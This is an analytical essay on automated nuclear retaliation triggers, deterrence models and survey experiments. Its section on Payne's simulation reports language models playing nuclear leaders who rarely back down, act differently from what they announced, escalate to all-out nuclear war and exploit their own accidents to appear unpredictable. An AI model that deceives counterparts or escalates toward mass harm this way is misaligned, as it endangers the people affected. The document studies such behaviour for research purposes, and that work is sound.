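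The owner of a retaliation trigger might react the same way. A state with good shelters, or a company with spare servers, would lose less from a misfire and could therefore risk setting off more dangerous crises. Protection against accidents is still worth having, but the owner may offset some of its benefit by taking more risks.

### When the risk weakens the defender

A shared danger frightens both sides, including the one that is supposed to respond. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram (2025) works out when this helps deterrence and when it undermines it. In his model, a defender first chooses how strong to make its conventional forces. A challenger then decides whether to try to take something of value, and the defender decides whether to fight for it or give it up.

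If they fight, the war can end in a conventional victory for either side or in an accidental nuclear exchange. Let p be the defender's chance of winning a war that stays conventional, and n the rate at which accidents turn wars nuclear. That rate is higher where states have automated their launch decisions, among other things. Let v be the value of the prize, c the cost of fighting per unit of time, and N the loss from a nuclear exchange, all taken here to be the same for both sides. A constant, α, sets how quickly conventional wars end. The challenger stays out if war would not pay, which requires

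p ≥ αv / (c + nN)

and the defender is willing to fight if

p ≥ 1 − αv / (c + nN)

Deterrence requires both conditions to hold. A higher accident rate makes the first easier to meet and the second harder. The table shows this with invented values of α = 1, v = 0.8, c = 1 and N = 200.

| Accident rate n | p needed to discourage the challenger | p needed for the defender to fight | p needed for deterrence |
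|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.001 | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.003 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.005 | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 16% | 84% | 84% |

A small risk that a war will turn nuclear lets the defender get by with a weaker army. A larger risk makes the defender reluctant to fight, which the challenger can exploit. At a rate of 0.02, the defender needs a stronger army than it would if nuclear weapons did not exist. All of these risks are small. At a rate of 0.003, an evenly matched war would turn nuclear only about once in 1,300 times.

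Schram suggests that accident risk strengthened the defence of West Germany, which both sides valued highly. In Vietnam, where less was at stake, accident risk could have weakened the American position. Using tactical nuclear weapons there would have raised the danger of a wider nuclear war, and the United States might have had to commit even more troops to remain willing to fight. These are interpretations based on the model, and both cases have other explanations.

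A committed agent has no choice about fighting, so only the challenger's condition applies. In this model, more danger then always makes deterrence easier, though the agent still has to fight any war it fails to deter.

Schram also finds that accident risk can make states act faster and with more force. Evenly matched armies fight for longer, and a longer war leaves more time for accidents. A state can therefore reduce the danger by sending enough troops to win quickly, or sometimes by sending fewer and losing quickly. He applies this to the Soviet invasion of Hungary in November 1956, when 30,000 troops encircled Budapest and crushed the revolution within eight days. Khrushchev later told his son that the Americans might not have had time to intervene. Schram concedes that a government may have many reasons to end a revolution quickly.

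Any threat that builds up over time is weaker against an adversary that can act quickly. In the ten-day crisis, the risk of a misfire puts pressure on an adversary that has to hold out. An adversary that could achieve its aim in one day would face a 1% risk, and it would have a reason to hurry because the risk grows with each day.

A dangerous posture may not prove that its owner is determined, either. In an earlier model by Powell, which Schram compares with his own, a defender can raise the nuclear risk directly and suffers no loss from doing so unless war breaks out. A defender that has no intention of fighting can adopt the same posture, so a determined one can distinguish itself only by sometimes going to war. In Schram's model, a determined defender can prove its resolve without a fight by building a larger army, which is expensive from the start. A trigger that its owner arms only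 in wartime would have the same drawback as the posture in Powell's model, because a bluffing owner could install one just as easily.

### Whether automation removes the choice

Schelling's slope leaves out the decisions people make after they slip. Pauly and McDermott point out that an accident does not start a nuclear war by itself. After a collision, a false warning or even the accidental use of one nuclear weapon, a leader still has to decide to respond. They suggest replacing the slope with a series of ledges. A climber who falls lands on the next ledge, perhaps injured, and can still choose whether to climb back up or go further down.

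The Cuban missile crisis supports them. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters sent to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles. Soviet forces shot down another spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission. American radars also gave several false warnings of missile attacks. Events were partly out of control, but neither government answered any of these incidents with a nuclear strike.

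Pauly and McDermott quote Powell's 1985 argument that a threat which leaves something to chance still depends on somebody acting irrationally. If leaders always decide rationally, nothing is left to chance, which is a serious problem for brinkmanship. Pauly and McDermott answer that leaders are not reliably rational. Anger, humiliation, panic or a misreading of the enemy could lead one of them to escalate, and neither side can be sure that the other will keep its temper. On this view, brinkmanship works because people still have the power to choose and may choose badly.

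They make a passing exception for a doomsday machine that already exists, and a fully automatic retaliation trigger is such a machine. It punishes without anyone having to lose their temper, so an adversary that trusts its opponent to stay calm still has something to fear. This is an advantage for Schelling's purposes, but by most accounts it is also why Soviet planners rejected the fully automatic version of Perimeter.

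Even with an automated trigger, somebody still has to decide to arm it at the start of a crisis. If that person can also disarm it, the adversary may expect them to do so as the danger grows. Each side then still waits for the other to back down, but the owner's choice is whether to disarm the trigger instead of whether to launch. An owner who cannot disarm the trigger avoids this problem, but has to rely on the machine to detect when the adversary has given in.

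If the trigger accidentally fires at another nuclear power, the damage to that country is also certain, but what happens to the trigger's owner depends on how the victim's surviving leaders respond. They might accept that it was an accident, especially if the strike was small. But Pauly and McDermott argue that leaders tend to see an adversary as more united and in control of its forces than it is. They could therefore easily mistake a misfire for an ordered attack.

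## What experiments show about automated threats

No historical record shows how leaders respond to a threat of automatic nuclear retaliation, so researchers use hypothetical crises. Some ask people what they would support, and others have language models play the leaders.

### A Russian threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain about a crisis set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the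 order, and in the second, the automatic system is on.

Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and the chance that Russia would use one by mistake even if NATO did not cross it. They also rated their support for crossing the line on a seven-point scale. The table shows how automating the threat affected their answers.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
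|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 UK citizens | about 1,060 UK citizens | 117 members of Parliament |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | up 12.3 points | up | no significant change |
| Perceived chance of mistaken use | up over 13 points | up | no significant change |
| Support for crossing the line | down | no significant change | down about 9 points |

In Study 1 (September 2023), 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about Putin's own threat. Support for crossing the line to defend Estonia was still between 42% and 47%.

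In Study 1's automated version, Schwartz and Horowitz stressed that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped that sentence and the matching sentence about Putin from Study 2 (February 2024) because a human might be able to override a real system. Respondents again thought the automated threat was more dangerous, but their support for crossing the line was not significantly lower.

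Study 3 (October 2024) used the milder wording. Because there were so few MPs, Schwartz and Horowitz showed each one both versions in random order. The nine-point fall in support amounts to about ten people.

The apparent size of this effect depends on the measure. In an earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz also report how MPs responded to a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, the automated threat reduced the share who supported crossing the line by 13.3 percentage points. About nine of those points came from automation and about four from making the nuclear threat explicit. But on the full seven-point scale, making the threat explicit moved the average by 0.39, and automation added 0.18. Automation may therefore have stopped some MPs near the middle of the scale from supporting the crossing without changing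 most opinions by much.

### Two risks that rose together

If a threat deters in proportion to H − F, as Myerson argues, automation should have made little difference to deterrence in Study 1. H corresponds to the perceived chance of nuclear use after NATO crosses the line, and F to the perceived chance of mistaken use if NATO holds back. Automation raised H by 12.3 points and F by slightly more than 13, so H − F fell by about one point. A survey of 800 people cannot measure such a small change reliably, but there is no sign that H − F grew.

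The MPs' average estimates lead to the same conclusion:

| | Nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Mistaken use if it does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin decides | 38.5% | 26.3% | 12.2 points |
| Automated launch | 39.1% | 28.2% | 10.9 points |

Under the deterrence condition, (H − F) × L ≥ G, Putin's own threat should deter MPs who think a nuclear strike is at least 8.2 times as bad as failing to defend Estonia. The automated threat should deter only those who think it is at least 9.2 times as bad. Automation should therefore have made MPs slightly more willing to act, if anything, but their support fell.

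### Why respondents might still back down

The public may not have given the two risks equal weight. People may feel more responsible for a nuclear attack that follows their own government's decision than for one that happens by mistake. If respondents in Study 1 gave mistaken use half as much weight, automation raised the extra danger of crossing the line by nearly six points, and if they ignored mistaken use, by the full 12.3 points.

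A statistical analysis in the 2025 version gives this explanation some support. Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that the perceived chance of nuclear use after NATO crosses the line accounts for over 25% of automation's effect on willingness to cross it, which could still leave most of the effect unexplained. This explanation also can't account for the shift among MPs, whose estimates of both risks hardly changed.

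Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons for the MPs' response. The first is uncertainty. An MP might give the same best guess for both threats but feel less sure of it when a computer is in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a machine. Backing down then looks like a way to avoid the worst outcome. This explanation requires the MP to dislike uncertainty itself, since someone who cares only about the average result should treat a chance equally likely to be 20% or 60% as if it were 40%. The MP must also feel less sure about what happens if NATO crosses the line than about the risk of a mistake while it holds back.

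The second suggestion is that an MP may find it politically easier to back down if they can justify the decision to the public by pointing to an unprecedented automated system. The MP could then change position without thinking that the danger had changed.

A third possibility is that automation made the punishment seem worse. Putin threatens to use "at least one" weapon, and respondents may have thought a machine was more likely to fire many, or would be harder to stop after the first. In the condition for deterrence, this would raise L and leave H and F unchanged. The surveys can't test this because the outcomes Schwartz and Horowitz describe don't include the expected size of the attack.

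Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that fear of accidents could encourage the target to back down. But Schelling's kind of threat works only if backing down reduces the danger. The question about mistaken use asked what would happen if NATO did not cross the line, so respondents who feared a mistake saw that danger even if NATO gave in. They may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once it had secured Estonia, but Putin's threat does not include that promise.

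Finally, chance may have contributed to the result among MPs. Its p-value was about 0.02, so a difference at least this large would appear about 2% of the time if automation had no effect. Study 3 had three main outcomes, and if they were independent, at least one would produce a p-value this low by chance about 6% of the time. Study 2 used the same wording on a much larger sample and found no significant effect on willingness to cross the line. However, each of its respondents saw only one of the two threats, which makes small effects harder to detect.

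### What a fictional crisis cannot show

The respondents knew from the scenario that the automatic system was on, but a real government would have to find out. In a later commentary, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz observe that no state is likely to prove it has such a system by sharing the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. They add that if automation strengthens threats, states have a reason to pretend that they have automated, and they argue that a reasonable suspicion may be enough to make the other side consider backing down. That is plausible, but the experiments did not vary how sure respondents could be that the system existed.

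The commentary describes the changes of 9 to 13 points as "meaningful but modest". Even these changes may not carry over to a real decision, because survey respondents do not have to live with the loss of Estonia or with a nuclear attack. In a real crisis, governments would also receive intelligence, talk to allies and hear from Moscow. Public opinion can constrain leaders, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, but it does not determine what they do.

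The threat in the scenario also protects a conquest, whereas a retaliation trigger normally responds to an attack on its owner. A threat to retaliate for such an attack is more believable even without automation, so automation may add less. Schwartz and Horowitz expect automated threats to keep an advantage in longer-term deterrence, but they leave that for later research.

The surveys also tell us little about the long-term downsides of making such threats. Schwartz and Horowitz predicted that automation would make the public feel more threatened by Russia and more supportive of military spending. Study 1 found no significant effect on either. One reason may be that any explicit nuclear threat already frightened respondents so much that automation could add little to their fear.

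No version of the scenario gave the system's error rates, which is the most important omission for threshold setting. Respondents had to guess how often the system would retaliate by mistake and how often it would fail to retaliate when it should, and automation changed both guesses. Rizzolli and Stanca set both error rates in their experiment on theft, so they could separate the effect of missing offenders from the effect of punishing innocents.

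### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, but could then do something else.

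The simulation included accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level (announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, or anything more extreme), there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with an action one to three steps more extreme. The chance was higher if the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as high. The simulation told only that model about the accident. Its opponent saw the more extreme action, although the first model could explain what had happened in a public statement.

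Accidents occurred in 86% of the games and caused two of the three moves to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several smaller nuclear strikes in the other. In both cases, the accident turned its choice into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

The models rarely backed down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after only 18% of those that used a nuclear weapon or went further. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

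These rates combine deliberate and accidental actions, so they do not directly measure how often models forgave an accident. Since the opponent could not see which actions were accidental, it probably responded to most accidents as it did to other escalations. An accident could look like deceit, because it often exceeded what the model had announced. The simulation kept the worst such breaches in the opponent's memory for ten turns or more, though they gradually faded. At a 10% accident rate, 268 actions would include only about 27 accidents, and a forgiveness rate based on them would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

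Some models tried to take advantage of their own accidents. After one, Gemini planned to exploit its opponent's belief that Gemini was more willing to take risks than it was. GPT-5.2 also treated an accident as a chance to appear unpredictable. Schelling saw a similar advantage in risks that nobody fully controls, but the tactic doesn't seem to have worked reliably. Gemini presented unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns and won only four of its twelve games against the other models, while Claude did so in 14% of its turns and won eight.

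The rules of the game also favoured retaliation, because the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory and a model that backed down lost it. The scenarios included warnings of disaster if a leader looked weak, and in one, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In the server example, by contrast, both companies gain from keeping the agreement, so an agent has more reason not to retaliate over a doubtful overrun.

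How aggressively a model played depended heavily on the situation. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's most extreme action was typically to move nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it typically went beyond threatening the enemy's cities and won six of eight games. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two. Still, an owner who tested an agent only in calm conditions could badly misjudge how it would respond to an alarm in a crisis.

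The opponent mattered as well. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the crisis lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear warnings. Claude's game against itself reached the nuclear level on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Each model played itself only once, so these results are not reliable averages. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Models also differ in ordinary repeated games. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions. According to Payne's summary, Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when hostile opponents exploited them, and Anthropic's adapted more flexibly. These broad tendencies do not show how well a model distinguishes a mistake from an attack.

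### Accidental provocations and false alarms

An accident in Payne's simulation is a real escalation that the agent responsible did not intend. A detector that reported it would be correct, so none of the figures above measures how often an agent retaliates after a false alarm.

The simulation is more informative about what might follow a misfire. A state hit by an unprovoked automatic strike is in much the same position as a model whose opponent has escalated by accident, because it can see the harm without knowing the cause. If the state responded as the models usually did, a single misfire could start a longer exchange.

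*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) describes a tournament design in which language models write a strategy in advance and a program follows it for 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. A strategy fixed in advance is closer to a retaliation trigger than a model that decides afresh each turn. In some matches, each player's move has a 10% chance of being reversed, so at least one move is reversed in about 19% of rounds. Like the accidents in Payne's simulation, these reversals are not false alarms, because the move itself changes.

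### What a direct test would measure

To study misfires, an experimenter could place an unreliable detector between two agents. Each round, one agent decides whether to provoke the other, and the other sees only the detector's report. The experimenter knows whether a provocation occurred and sets the detector's hit rate and misfire rate, which both agents learn beforehand.

In a first test, punishment would follow every alarm automatically. One group of agents would face a hit rate of 50% and a misfire rate of 0%, and another would face 90% and 40%. H − F is 50 points in both groups, so agents that care only about their average result should provoke equally often. Agents that mainly fear what happens after a provocation, as some of the British respondents may have done, should provoke less in the second group. If the true provocation rates were 30% and 40%, about 360 independent games per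 group would give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A second test would let the agent that receives the report decide whether to punish. The experimenter would hold the hit rate constant and either raise the misfire rate or make provocations rarer. As provocations became rarer, an agent that commits the base-rate fallacy would trust each alarm as much as before. The experimenter would measure how often the agent punishes an innocent partner, how many real provocations it leaves unanswered, and whether the partner provokes more as punishment becomes less certain. Experiments with people, such as Rojas's on price wars, already record similar choices.

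The experiment should continue after each wrongful punishment to see whether the innocent agent retaliates and how long cooperation takes to recover. Some games could let the agent that punished by mistake apologise, even though it would have followed its rule correctly and only been misinformed. *From Apology to Action* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma to study when language models apologise, whether they then cooperate and how their opponents respond.

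Researchers could adapt the Estonia survey in the same way. Some respondents would read that the automated system has a 60% chance of launching if NATO crosses the line and a 20% chance of launching by mistake if NATO does not. Others would read 75% and 35%. Crossing the line adds 40 points to the risk in both groups, so lower support for crossing it in the second group would show that people respond to the overall level of danger as well as to the part they can avoid.
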